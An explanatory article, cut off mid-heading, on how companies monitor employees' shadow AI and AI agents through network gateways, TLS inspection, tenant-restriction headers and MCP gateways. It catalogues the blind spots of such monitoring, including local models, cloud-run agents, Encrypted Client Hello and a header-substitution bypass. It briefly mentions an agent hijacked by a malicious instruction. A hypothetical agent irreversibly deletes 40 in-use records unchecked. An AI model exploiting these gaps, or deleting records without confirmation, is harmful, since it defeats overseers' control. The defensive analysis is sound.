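# How organisations oversee AI use by employees and AI agents, and who is accountable for what agents do

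## How AI tools and agents reach a company's systems

Oversight of AI at work covers the methods an organisation uses to find out which AI tools its staff use and what AI agents do across its systems. Employees have long used software that their IT department never approved, usually because they had a job to finish and the official tool was slow to arrive. This is called *shadow IT*. Similarly, *shadow AI* is the use of AI tools or agents that the organisation has not approved.

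Some organisations look for AI use by checking their networks, the records that AI providers keep, or employees' devices. Others focus on limiting what agents may do. Whichever approach they take, it is hard to work out which person, if any, is accountable when software acting on someone's behalf causes damage.

### Chatbots and agents

A chatbot returns text. An employee opens a web page, pastes in a paragraph or a customer list, reads the reply and decides what to do with it. Confidential data can leak this way, as happened at Samsung before it banned such tools in 2023, but nothing in the employer's systems changes unless the employee changes it.

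An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and tools carry them out. The program sends the model a request and a list of available tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and its inputs, such as a file to open. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which chooses the next action. This repeats until the model's reply marks the task as finished. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent by three conditions: it reaches a language model, over the internet or on the same machine; it runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions; and it has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command line, the file system or a browser. The definition is deliberately broad, covering commercial coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex as well as a script of a few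 dozen lines that an employee wrote in an afternoon. Such a script has no installer, so an inventory of installed products will not list it.

For the company, the important difference between a chatbot and a desktop agent is that the agent normally runs under the employee's own user account, with the employee's access rights. If the employee can delete a folder, so can the agent, and no administrator has to grant it permission. Programmers were the first to use agents every day, but Canale and Soulis describe general-purpose desktop agents spreading to analysts, marketers and managers.

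Security vendors also use the word "agent" for software installed on a laptop to monitor it (an "endpoint agent"), and they call a product "agentless" if it needs no such software. An agentless product can therefore exist solely to monitor AI agents. *Monitoring client* is a clearer name for the installed software. *Agentless monitoring* then means oversight without a monitoring client on the device, through network traffic or connections to cloud services.

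### MCP servers and access tokens

An agent needs tools and permission to use them on other systems. Many tools now come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an AI agent through this protocol. Many MCP servers are small programs that the agent's software starts on the same laptop. An MCP server for an accounting system might let the agent search the suppliers, change a record or delete a record. Canale and Soulis quote a warning in the protocol's documentation that a local server "runs with your user account permissions". They also cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, in which the share of usage involving tools that change something, rather than only read it, rose from 27 to 65 per cent.

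Permission usually takes the form of an access token, a digital credential that lets its holder use a service within stated limits, called scopes. When an employee connects an agent to a cloud service, the service typically shows a page listing the scopes, the employee accepts, and the service issues a token. The agent sends that token with each later request and never needs the password. With an ordinary token, the service checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the request, but not whether a person or a program is holding it. An agent that uses an employee's own token therefore looks to the service just like the employee, which is called impersonation. In delegation, by contrast, the agent acts under its own identity with authority that a named person has passed to it.

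Agents can also have their own accounts and credentials, which security staff call non-human identities. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that these identities often have elevated privileges and are hard to inventory. Forty-six per cent of organisations secure them in their AI workflows, according to *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary of IBM's research by the American law firm Baker Donelson.

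### Forty supplier records

In a hypothetical case that combines these parts, an analyst in a company's finance department asks a desktop agent to merge duplicate supplier records. The agent calls a model over the internet to plan the job. It reads the analyst's notes on suspected duplicates from a spreadsheet on the laptop, then uses the analyst's access token to fetch the matching records from the accounting system. It sends the names and addresses to a cloud-hosted agent run by another firm, which compares them and returns a list of pairs. Forty of those pairs are not duplicates, because the two records belong to separate branches of the same supplier and the company buys from both. The desktop agent keeps one record from each pair and deletes the other, so 40 records that were still in use are lost. The accounting system's audit log, which records who did what and when, shows the analyst's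 name beside every deletion.

| Step | Where someone could watch it | Where someone could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst gives the agent the task | Device: a monitoring client can list the agent and the MCP servers it starts | Device: a rule against unapproved programs |
| The agent calls the model | Network: a connection to the AI provider. Provider: the request itself | Network: a block on the provider's address. Provider: refusal of the account |
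| The agent reads the spreadsheet | Device | Device: file permissions |
| The agent fetches supplier records with the token | Accounting system: a request in the analyst's name. Network: the connection, if it crosses the company's network | Accounting system: refusal of a token without the right scope |
| The agent hands the comparison to the cloud-hosted agent | Network: one outgoing connection. Provider: the other firm's logs | Network: a block on that firm's address |
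| The agent deletes 40 records | Accounting system: 40 entries in the audit log | Accounting system: refusal, or a hold until a person approves |

Reading the spreadsheet produces no network traffic, but its contents leave the laptop a moment later because the model has to receive them to choose the next action. Someone watching the network would ordinarily see only an encrypted connection. To read the supplier names, the company would need TLS inspection, in which its network gateway (a proxy that the company's traffic passes through) decrypts web traffic, reads it and encrypts it again before sending it on.

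The AI provider receives the full text of each request to the model, so its records could show how the model came to choose the deletions. The company's access to those records depends on which account the analyst used to sign in to the agent. If it was a personal account, the company would have no administrator's view of it. An agent can also reach a model by several routes. Canale and Soulis list providers' own services, cloud platforms that resell them, aggregators that offer many models through one address, relays under arbitrary domain names, and models that run on the laptop with no outside traffic. They note that changing a single setting is often enough to switch an agent from one to another.

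The cloud-hosted agent is the hardest part to track. The analyst's laptop sends it a request and receives a list. Any models or tools the agent used in between ran on another firm's machines, so the company can't observe that activity from the laptop or its own network.

That leaves the accounting system, where the harm occurs and where an administrator could prevent it without knowing anything about AI. But the deletions also look most ordinary there, because the token is valid, the scope allows deletion, and the analyst has the right to delete suppliers. The administrator could not have withheld the deletion scope without blocking the job the analyst wanted done, since merging two records means removing one.

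None of the mechanics depends on whether the company approved the desktop agent. Approval mostly affects whether anyone is looking.

### How common unapproved use is

Published figures range from about a quarter of employees to about four fifths. A University of Melbourne team ran the largest survey, with funding from the university and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. The survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, including 32,352 employees. Of the employees, about 58 per cent used AI at work at least every few months. Almost half admitted using it in ways that broke their organisation's policies; KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025) gives the figure as 44 per cent.

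That 44 per cent measures how many employees admitted breaking a rule, although KPMG treats it as a sign of how widespread shadow AI is. An employee who pastes payroll data into the approved chatbot may well break a policy without using shadow AI, and an employee whose company has no policy cannot break one. Only 41 per cent of employees said their organisation had a policy on generative AI, slightly fewer than admitted breaking a rule. Either the two percentages have different bases or some respondents had other rules in mind.

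Lenovo, the computer maker, asked more directly in a survey of 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 workers, in December 2025 and January 2026. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that between a fifth and a third of workers were using AI outside the oversight of their IT teams. The security company BlackFog found a higher share when it surveyed 2,000 employees in Britain and the United States, at companies with more than 500 staff. According to IT Brief's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (January 2026), 49 per cent used AI tools at work that their employer had not approved. BlackFog also found that 51 per cent had connected AI tools to other work systems without approval from IT, which is the survey result closest to the supplier case. That share is slightly larger than the share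 using unapproved tools, so if both percentages cover all respondents, some people must have connected tools that their employer had approved.

The figure near the top of the range comes from a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn study of 31,000 people, cited by Canale and Soulis, which found that 78 per cent of AI users brought their own AI tools to work. Since 75 per cent of knowledge workers in the study used generative AI, those who brought their own tools made up a little under three fifths of knowledge workers. Some of them presumably had employers who did not object.

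Managers' guesses are higher still. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 senior staff at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Interviewees at every organisation but one described shadow AI as common, and some guessed that 80 or 90 per cent of people used it. The remaining organisation had blocked unapproved tools early and comprehensively. These are impressions from people who by definition cannot see all shadow AI use, and the researchers did not design the study to produce a percentage.

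Much of the spread in these estimates comes from surveys asking different people different questions. "Outside IT oversight", "not approved", "against policy" and "my own tool" mean four different things. Results also vary by country. Gillespie and colleagues found that 72 per cent of employees in emerging economies regularly used AI at work, compared with 49 per cent in advanced ones. Several sponsors also sell related products or services. BlackFog's products stop data from leaving a company, KPMG offers services for governing shadow AI, and Lenovo has a digital workplace business. That does not make their numbers wrong, but a sponsor chooses the questions and the headline. The Melbourne team ran its survey independently of its funders, which counts in its favour, though its question fits shadow AI less well than Lenovo's or BlackFog's. It seems fair to estimate that somewhere between a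 fifth and a half of employees at large companies use tools that are unapproved in the strict sense.

These surveys mostly concern chatbots and similar tools rather than agents. The Australian interviewees reported no unapproved use of agents. But Canale and Soulis cite one vendor's measurements of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8 per cent of developers had at least one MCP server installed. Nobody seems to have reliably measured how many analysts already run something like the agent in the supplier case.

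### What breaches cost

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the annual study usually cited for the cost of shadow AI, and IBM sponsors and analyses it. The 2026 edition covered 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026, and IBM (2026) put the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million. Security incidents involving shadow AI affected 43 per cent of the sample, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. Baker Donelson reports that these incidents cost $5.39 million on average, up from $4.63 million and about $400,000 more than the average for all breaches.

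Another figure in circulation, $670,000, comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). It is the difference in average breach cost between organisations with high levels of shadow AI ($4.74 million) and those with little or none ($4.07 million). In the same report, breaches that themselves involved shadow AI cost only about $200,000 more than the average breach.

These figures show association, not cause. IBM tested each cost factor in isolation, but a company with sprawling systems and too few security staff could easily have both more shadow AI and more expensive breaches. The method cannot separate the effect of shadow AI from the effects of those other problems. IBM lists further limits in the 2025 edition: the sample is not statistical, so margins of error do not apply; the costs are extrapolations; and the analysis leaves out variables that might explain the results.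 ComplexDiscovery points out in *Policy without control* (2026) that each year's sample is new, so the jump from 20 to 43 per cent does not track changes at any particular company. It adds that IBM sells the kinds of security product that the findings favour. Every organisation in the study had already suffered a breach, so the data also cannot show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely.

### Three questions about the deleted records

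The supplier case might never appear in a study of data breaches, because no outsider stole anything. It is closer to what writers on AI call an *accountability gap*, in which an agent causes harm and no person can be identified, had real control, or can be made to answer for it. The term combines three separate questions, and each has a different answer in this case.

The audit log links the deletions to the analyst, who asked for a merge and never saw the 40 pairs. But the desktop agent sent the deletions, using a list that the cloud-hosted agent had drawn up.

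The question of who could have stopped it is about control, and it has more possible answers. The analyst could have stopped it if the agent had shown the list and waited. The administrator could have stopped it by not letting one token delete supplier records in bulk, and the firm behind the cloud-hosted agent could have done so by marking the doubtful pairs.

Who is accountable depends on the law, contracts and the terms of the analyst's job. A supplier whose invoice goes unpaid will turn to the company, whichever name is in the log. Better records would help show who made the deletions, but they might only identify an analyst who had no practical chance to prevent them.

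## The case for watching the network

The analyst's desktop agent could do very little without the network, because it had to call an outside model to plan each step. Each call included the conversation so far, so anyone able to read the last call before the deletions would have seen a record of nearly the whole job.

Supporters of network oversight argue that even a home-made script that appears in no inventory has to send requests out if its model runs elsewhere. If the company routes its traffic through a network gateway, it can log, change or stop those requests in one place, whatever software produced them.

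WitnessAI, a security company, sells a product built on this argument. The company says in *Observe All AI Usage* that the product can detect more than 4,000 AI applications without a monitoring client or browser extension. It also advertises "100%" visibility into every AI interaction, but no gateway can deliver that when the model runs on the laptop itself. Cloudflare, Netskope and Cato Networks sell gateways with similar functions. Broadcom, which makes chips and infrastructure software, is also looking for shadow AI in network traffic, according to Gayton's *Infrastructure software targets shadow AI in the packet path* (2026).

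These companies also argue that one set of rules can cover people and agents. Rick Caccia, WitnessAI's chief executive, says in Help Net Security's *WitnessAI Agentic Control secures AI agents, tools, and MCP server access* that a security chief can "write a rule once" and have it hold for every employee, chat application and custom agent. This is a reasonable claim for protecting data. A rule against sending suppliers' bank details to an outside model works the same whether an analyst pastes them into a chatbot or an agent sends them. The gateway doesn't have to tell the two apart, so the rule still works when the agent runs under the analyst's own account.

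The gateway can also prevent harm, because it receives requests on their way out and can refuse to pass them on. An audit log shows a deletion only after it has happened.

Some official guidance supports the general approach, though it was written for all network traffic and not for AI in particular. The Australian Signals Directorate (2022), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, lists "Unseen traffic is unmanaged risk" among its gateway principles, last updated in September 2026. It advises organisations to block all traffic they have not explicitly allowed. It says a single central gateway gives consistent control and high visibility, but warns that this setup concentrates failures in one place and often gives users a worse connection.

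### How a prompt passes through the gateway

The company first has to route traffic to the gateway. In an office, the network can do this. A laptop at home usually needs a setting or a small forwarding program, so the claim that there is nothing to install holds best for people working in the office.

Next, the gateway matches the destination to a catalogue of AI services. *Unmasking the Unseen*, by Kagan and Steinberger, describes how Cloudflare does this. The gateway compares the server's name with Cloudflare's list of applications, and an administrator marks each AI application as approved, unapproved or in review. The server's name is normally readable even when the connection is encrypted, so a company can block an unapproved service without decrypting the traffic. To see what an employee sent to an allowed service, the company needs TLS inspection, which decrypts the traffic. Cloudflare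 also requires inspection for its reports on which employees use which applications.

Once the text is readable, data-loss rules check it for material that should not leave the organisation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateway Technology Guides* (2025) list the usual techniques in a chapter on email. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it matches only an exact copy. A fuzzy hash also matches near copies. A regular expression describes a pattern, such as the 16 digits of a payment card, and a keyword rule looks for particular words. The same techniques work on prompts, but they detect some secrets better than others. For example, a list of suppliers' names and addresses is hard to distinguish from any other address list.

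Some vendors therefore add a classifier, a model trained to judge what a message is for. WitnessAI says its classifiers assess intent across a whole conversation, and according to Help Net Security, its platform catches 99.3 per cent of real violations of its rules for employees' AI use. This figure, the true positive rate, doesn't measure how often the system stops something harmless, and WitnessAI's announcement gives no figure for that.

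The missing false-alarm rate matters because most prompts are harmless. Suppose employees send 10,000 prompts a day and 50 of them break a rule. At 99.3 per cent, the classifier would catch nearly all 50. If it also flagged one in every hundred harmless prompts, it would raise about 100 false alarms, which would make up about two thirds of the security team's warnings. The 99.3 per cent figure also relates to employees' use, so it does not show how well the product judges an agent's tool calls.

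The gateway then allows the request, blocks it or does something in between. Cloudflare's customers can tell the employee why the gateway blocked a prompt, forbid only file uploads, or run the session in a remote browser where they can restrict copying and pasting. WitnessAI's gateway can redact a prompt, replacing sensitive details with stand-ins before the text leaves the customer's company, or send a sensitive request to a model that the customer runs itself.

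### The alerts at CISA

Automated monitoring caught a disclosure at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend the American government's civilian networks. In early August 2025 its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT. Security sensors flagged the uploads repeatedly, according to Cyber Security News' *CISA Chief Uploaded Sensitive Documents into Public ChatGPT*. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, was blocking ChatGPT for other staff at the time, but Gottumukkala had obtained special permission from CISA's chief information officer. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* reports that the uploads led to a department-level review of whether federal information had been exposed.

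These accounts rest on a single Politico report of 27 January 2026, which relied on four department officials. *CISA Acting Director's ChatGPT Uploads Again Draw Internal Anonymous Claims* (Pandagle, 2026) reports that the department later confirmed the temporary permission. On 5 February Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to the acting director to ask whether the allegations were accurate and whether anyone had tried to have OpenAI remove the uploaded documents. He also requested a copy of every document.

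If the officials were right, the monitoring raised an alert but did not stop the documents from reaching ChatGPT. The block on the service could have stopped them, but a manager had lifted it for one person. It is also unclear how much network monitoring contributed to the detection, because the sensors could have been at a gateway or on the acting director's own computer. The documents also carried a standard marking, which is about the easiest thing for a keyword rule to find, and an unmarked contract would have been harder to detect.

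### What TLS inspection involves

TLS is the encryption behind web addresses that begin with "https". When a browser or an agent connects to an AI provider, the provider's server presents a certificate that links the server's name to an encryption key. The device accepts the certificate if a certificate authority that the device trusts has signed it. This check confirms that the device has reached the provider and not an impostor.

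TLS inspection lets a company's gateway read encrypted traffic. The company creates its own certificate authority and adds that authority's certificate to the trusted list on every device. When the analyst's agent tries to reach the model, the gateway intercepts the connection and completes it using a certificate that it generates in the provider's name and signs with the company's authority. The gateway then opens a second encrypted connection to the real provider and passes messages between the agent and the provider, which it can read in plain text.

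A company that wants to read prompts therefore still has to install a certificate on each device, though a certificate is much lighter than monitoring software. The company can install it automatically on its own laptops. A contractor's own laptop is more awkward, because the contractor would have to let the company's gateway read their traffic.

Inspection exposes passwords, access tokens and private messages as well as prompts, because they pass through the gateway in readable form unless the company exempts the sites concerned. This raises questions about workers' privacy and makes the gateway a valuable target. A thief who obtained the signing key of the company's certificate authority could impersonate any website to the company's devices. The National Security Agency published advice on managing the risks of inspection in November 2019, and CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019)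 passed it on to administrators.

The best-known measurements of how interception weakens security come from an older study, *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017). It examined nearly eight billion connections to Firefox's update servers, a set of shopping sites and Cloudflare's network. Browsers and gateways set up encryption differently, so the researchers looked for connections that were labelled as coming from a browser but were not set up the way that browser would do it. They found interception on 4.0 per cent of the Firefox connections, 6.2 per cent of the shopping connections and 10.9 per cent of Cloudflare's American connections. Of the connections intercepted by a device on the network, 62 per cent had become less secure, and 58 per cent had severe weaknesses that could let an attacker intercept them later.

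The researchers also tested 12 corporate inspection products. With default settings, 11 of them left connections vulnerable to known attacks, and five introduced severe flaws, such as failing to check certificates correctly. A gateway with that flaw could connect to a fake website and present it to the employee as genuine.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often gateways weaken connections today. They describe products from early 2016, before the current version of TLS existed, and the researchers could not get a trial of Zscaler, a large cloud-based service. But devices still depend on the gateway. CISA's March 2017 alert, *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, explains that a device can verify only its own connection to the gateway and has to rely on the gateway to check the rest. The alert advised organisations to weigh the pros and cons before using an interception product,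 and to test whether it rejected bad certificates.

In June 2026 CISA told federal agencies that it no longer universally recommended decrypting and inspecting traffic, citing the complexity and added delay, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guide Helps Agencies Adopt SASE For Zero Trust*. CISA suggested instead analysing encrypted traffic for suspicious patterns, which a machine-learning system can do without fully decrypting it.

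Netskope objected in August in *CISA’s SASE Guidance Changes the TIC Compliance Calculus* (2026). It accepted that the engineering was difficult but argued that agencies should debate how to inspect traffic, not whether to. Without decryption, a security team might know that 200 megabytes went to a Microsoft address but not that an employee had uploaded government data to a personal storage account. The team would also know that someone had sent a prompt to an AI tool, but not what the prompt contained.

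Netskope sells inspection, but on this narrower point it is right. The supplier case shows how much depends on decryption, assuming that all the traffic passes through the gateway:

| Event | What the gateway can record without decryption | What decryption adds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calls the model | The provider's name, the time and the amount of data | The account, the conversation so far and the model's choice of tool |
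| The agent hands over the comparison | The other firm's address and the amount of data | The names and addresses sent, and the list that came back |
| The agent deletes 40 records | Connections to the accounting system | Each deletion request |

Pattern analysis might reveal an unusual burst of traffic to the accounting system, but it couldn't show that two branches of one supplier were about to be merged into a single record. CISA's doubts, however, are about inspecting an agency's traffic as a general rule, and a company can oversee AI without decrypting everything. It can use the catalogue to select connections to AI services for decryption and leave those to banking and health sites encrypted. That removes some of the delay and much of the intrusion, though the devices still have to trust the company's certificate authority.

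### Admitting only company accounts

Decryption also lets a company block employees' personal AI accounts without blocking its own. An employee's personal Claude account and the company's official one use the same website, so blocking the site would cut off both. Instead, the gateway can add a header, a labelled line inside a web request, so that the AI provider admits only the company's accounts. This is called a *tenant restriction*, because a *tenant* is one customer's separate area of a shared service.

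For Claude, Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* documents a header named `anthropic-allowed-org-ids`. Suppose the analyst has signed in to the desktop agent with a personal Claude account. The gateway decrypts the agent's request, adds the header with the company's ID and encrypts the request again. Anthropic then checks whether the account belongs to an organisation listed in the header. The personal account does not, so Anthropic returns error 403, the web's standard code for a forbidden request, with the message "Access restricted by network policy. Contact IT Administrator."

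The check covers the website, the desktop application, access tokens and API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to a service. It would therefore also block a home-made script that used the analyst's personal key. If the analyst switched to the company's account, the work would at least take place in an account that a company administrator manages.

ChatGPT uses the header `ChatGPT-Allowed-Workspace-Id` and hides every workspace that is not on the header's list, according to OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise*. An employee who belongs to both a company workspace and a personal one sees only the company's, and the 403 error appears only if no permitted workspace remains. People can also use ChatGPT without signing in, so the company has to block a separate set of addresses for logged-out use. OpenAI tells administrators to add the header only to requests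 to the ChatGPT website, so this set-up would not catch a script calling OpenAI's models through its separate address for programs.

The provider enforces the rule only on requests that include the header. Anthropic says that in Claude for Government, its service for public agencies, a request without the header isn't restricted at all. The gateway must also replace any copy of the header that the employee's software has already added. If it appends its own instead, ordinary traffic still works and nobody notices the mistake, but someone who supplies a different value may be able to get past the restriction. Anthropic suggests that the administrator test this by setting the gateway to permit an organisation that the agency doesn't own, then sending a request that already contains the agency's real number. A 403 error means that the gateway has correctly overwritten that number.

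The header has to go inside the encrypted request, so tenant restrictions cannot work without TLS inspection. Some applications prevent inspection through *certificate pinning*, which Microsoft explains as limiting an application to a specific set of certificates or keys, even if the device trusts others. ChatGPT's desktop and mobile applications do this, so they reject the gateway's substitute certificate. OpenAI lets a company add its own certificates to the application's list and distribute them through device-management software, but the company cannot do this on phones it does not manage. It can block the ChatGPT application on its network, but that also blocks employees who use the approved account.

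The method also works for services other than AI. Cato Networks' *Managing Tenant Restrictions for SaaS Apps (Tenant Restrictions Policy)* lists equivalent headers for Microsoft 365, Google, Slack and Dropbox. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that providers give customers a way to limit traffic to the right tenant, such as a header. Headers work only with providers that have chosen to support them, so a company would have to block other providers or control them separately.

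### Gateways for models and tools

A network gateway handles all kinds of web traffic, while an AI gateway is a proxy built for calls from applications and agents to models and tools. It can apply rules to a particular model or tool without working out what a general web request means. InfoQ's *An Evolutionary Architecture Pattern for Managing AI’s Pace of Change* describes the AI gateway as a central place for choosing models, identifying agents, controlling their actions and keeping audit records.

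Large cloud companies now sell these gateways. Cloudflare launched one in August 2026 that links AI use to individual identities, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Identity-Aware AI Gateway to track who is using AI* (2026). InfoQ's *Azure AI Gateway Reaches General Availability as a Standalone Service* (2026) reports that Microsoft made its own generally available in November, with control over models and MCP tools from different providers. The first 10,000 requests a month on Microsoft's gateway are free, so a small company could try it at little cost.

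An MCP gateway does this job for tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol. The simplest control is a list of approved MCP servers and tools. The gateway blocks an agent's request for any tool that is not on the list. WitnessAI says its version finds the agents in a company, identifies the tools each one reaches and scores known tools for security risks before anyone approves them.

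Okta, which sells systems for managing logins and identities, proposes a gateway that also holds the credentials. Okta's *The AI security blind spot in your enterprise* describes a developer who pastes long-lived access tokens for a code store and a messaging service into an agent's configuration file. The file is unprotected, and an attacker who takes over the agent with a malicious instruction could take the tokens too. Nobody can tell afterwards whether the agent or the developer took a given action.

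With Okta's Agent Gateway, the analyst's agent would hold only a short-lived token for the gateway. To delete a supplier, it would send the tool call to the gateway, which would verify the agent, check whether company policy let it use the deletion tool, and supply the credential for the accounting system. The gateway would then record the call against both the agent and the analyst. An administrator could stop the agent by withdrawing its access at the gateway instead of changing credentials in every system it used.

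The design addresses a real weakness, but Okta still describes it as a research release, open to customers who apply to test it. Okta's claims about complete attribution therefore describe what the product should do, and WitnessAI's account of its tool controls is also a vendor's description.

An approved-tool list or a short-lived token might not have saved the 40 records. The company would probably have approved the deletion tool, since the merge needed it, and every call would have come from the right agent on behalf of the right person. A limit on the number of calls might have helped more. If the gateway had stopped the agent after five deletions, at most five of the records would have been lost before the analyst looked at the list.

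An AI gateway also covers only the agents that connect through it. Okta's customers have to point each agent at the gateway's address, and an employee running an unapproved agent has no reason to do so. A company can partly fix this by using its network gateway to block direct connections to outside models and MCP servers, so that agents can reach them only through the AI gateway. This doesn't stop an agent from using an MCP server on the analyst's own laptop, which needs no outside connection.

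## What a network gateway cannot see

An MCP server on the analyst's laptop is only one of several places where an agent can work without a network gateway detecting it. Canale and Soulis list four structural limits of network monitoring: it doesn't identify which program made a call, it can't follow laptops that leave the company network, it misses models that run locally, and encryption hides more of the traffic than it used to. They built a tool that looks for agents on the device instead, so they have a stake in the comparison. But the limits they list follow from a gateway's position in the network, and most of them apply in the supplier case.

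### Which program made the call

Suppose a company has approved an application that uses Claude to draft replies to customers, and an analyst has written a script that also calls Claude. A gateway that doesn't decrypt traffic can't tell the two apart, because both connect to the same provider. Canale and Soulis argue that nobody can distinguish them by looking at the network, but a gateway that decrypts traffic can compare the account or key in each request, which separates the script from the application unless both use the same one. Requests often include the name of the program that sent them, but the program supplies that name itself and can give a false one.

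The problem also affects traffic to the accounting system. A connection from the analyst's laptop might come from the analyst's browser or from the agent, and without decryption, the gateway's log shows only that it came from the laptop.

### Laptops at home and models on the device

A laptop at home connects directly to the AI provider unless it has a forwarding program. Employees' own phones and computers normally don't have one, so the company has no record of work done on them until that work reaches a company system.

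Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run a model on the laptop, so an agent can use it without calling an outside provider. The gateway might have recorded the model's download, but that wouldn't show how anyone later used it. The agent's actions on other systems would still produce network traffic. If the analyst's agent had used a local model, its deletions would still have travelled to the accounting system, but the gateway would not have recorded the exchange with the model that led to them.

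An agent and a local MCP server exchange text inside the machine, without going through the gateway. But if the model is in the cloud, its instruction to use the tool comes in through the gateway, and the tool's result goes out in the next call to the model. A gateway that decrypts this traffic can read both, though they may reveal little. For example, an instruction to run a script could contain only the script's name. If the model and the tools are both on the machine, nothing reaches the gateway unless a tool contacts an outside system.

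### Encrypted Client Hello

A device opens an encrypted connection with a message called the ClientHello, which has traditionally included the server's name in readable form. A gateway looks up that name in its catalogue. In March 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, released *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for hiding the name.

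The method works best when one operator, such as a content-delivery network, handles connections for many websites. The operator publishes an encryption key, usually through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The device uses this key to encrypt an opening message containing the real server name. It then sends the encrypted message inside an outer one that gives a name belonging to the operator instead. The operator's server decrypts the inner message and passes the connection to the right website. Someone watching the network learns which operator the device contacted, but not which of the operator's websites.

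According to the standard, this "is not in itself sufficient to protect the identity of the server". The device normally has to look up the website's address before it connects, and an unencrypted DNS lookup reveals the name. The connection also exposes the server's numerical address. If only one service uses that address, the address identifies the service as well as a name would. Canale and Soulis, for example, can recognise connections to Anthropic's models because Anthropic publishes the address ranges it uses for them.

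But Rescorla and colleagues also note that devices can encrypt their DNS lookups and that many websites share an address. Where both are true, the server name was the main remaining clue to which site a device was visiting, and the new method hides it. A large AI provider with its own addresses is therefore still easy to recognise, but a small AI tool behind a shared content-delivery network may not be.

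On laptops it manages, a company can turn the feature off through a central policy, provided that the browser or other program obeys the setting. It can also decrypt the traffic at the gateway. If the device then accepts the gateway's certificate for the operator's public name, it may retry without the feature; otherwise the connection may fail. A gateway without a certificate that the device trusts cannot forge the signal to switch the feature off.

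Encrypted Client Hello hides server names, so it most weakens the lightest kind of monitoring, in which a company reads those names but not the contents. It also makes selective decryption harder. A gateway that uses the name to pick out AI services for decryption must either decrypt more connections or let some AI traffic pass uninspected.

### Services missing from the catalogue

A readable name helps only if the gateway's catalogue includes it. Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps compares a company's traffic logs with a catalogue of more than 31,000 applications, with separate categories for model providers and MCP servers. By default, it cannot discover an application missing from that catalogue, according to Microsoft's *Find your cloud app and calculate risk scores*. A customer can add a custom entry or suggest one to Microsoft, but someone has to know about the service first.

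A gateway can also miss traffic to services that are in the catalogue, because a vendor may use different addresses for its website, desktop program and phone application, and may change them at any time. Microsoft warns that a block can work inconsistently if the catalogue lacks one of those addresses. Canale and Soulis built a much smaller catalogue, with 184 entries for AI services, and an earlier version lacked one of Anthropic's address ranges.

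Traffic to a service that is missing from the catalogue still appears in the traffic log, but it isn't marked as AI use. A company can avoid much of this problem by blocking every destination it hasn't explicitly allowed, as the Australian Signals Directorate advises. This blocks new AI services until someone approves them, but it also blocks all the other new websites that employees need, which is presumably why many companies don't do it.

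### Agents that run in a provider's cloud

In the supplier case, one agent ran on another firm's machines while the analyst's own agent ran on the laptop. Running agents on the user's laptop is becoming less common. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* that Cowork, its agent for general office work, would keep working after the user closed the laptop and would run scheduled tasks with no device online. Cowork can do this because the tasks run on Anthropic's servers, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*. Since 6 October, all new Cowork tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run there, and users of those plans have no setting to change this. OpenAI's Workspace Agents also run in the provider's cloud and can follow a schedule, as Mehta (2026) notes in *The Insider Has Left the Building*.

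Even an agent on the laptop can act from the cloud. Claude reaches many outside tools through *remote connectors*, which link it to MCP servers on the internet. Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* says these connections start from Anthropic's servers, not the user's machine, even in the desktop application. In the supplier case, whether the deletions crossed the company's network would depend on whether the agent used a remote connector. The table assumes that the accounting system is an internet service run by another firm, that the laptop is in the office and that the gateway decrypts its traffic.

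| How the agent reaches the accounting system | Where the deletion requests come from | What the company's gateway can record |
|---|---|---|
| Through an MCP server on the laptop | The laptop | Each deletion request |
| Through a remote connector, with the agent on the laptop | Anthropic's servers | The laptop's exchanges with Anthropic, but not the deletion requests |
| Through a remote connector, in a scheduled cloud task | Anthropic's servers | Nothing while the task runs |

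With a remote connector, the desktop application may still receive some account of what the tool did, which a gateway that decrypts traffic could read. The scheduled task produces no laptop traffic to read. A tenant restriction wouldn't help while the task is running either, because its requests don't pass through the gateway.

The accounting system would still receive the deletion requests, but they would come from Anthropic's servers, and only the access token would link them to the analyst. Anthropic says that it doesn't forward users' network addresses or IDs to MCP servers, and that a server can identify individual users only if they sign in to it.

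If the MCP server is inside the company's private network, however, the company has to open its firewall to Anthropic's addresses. Every call then comes in through a point that the company controls and can log.

### Permitting a service but not a payment

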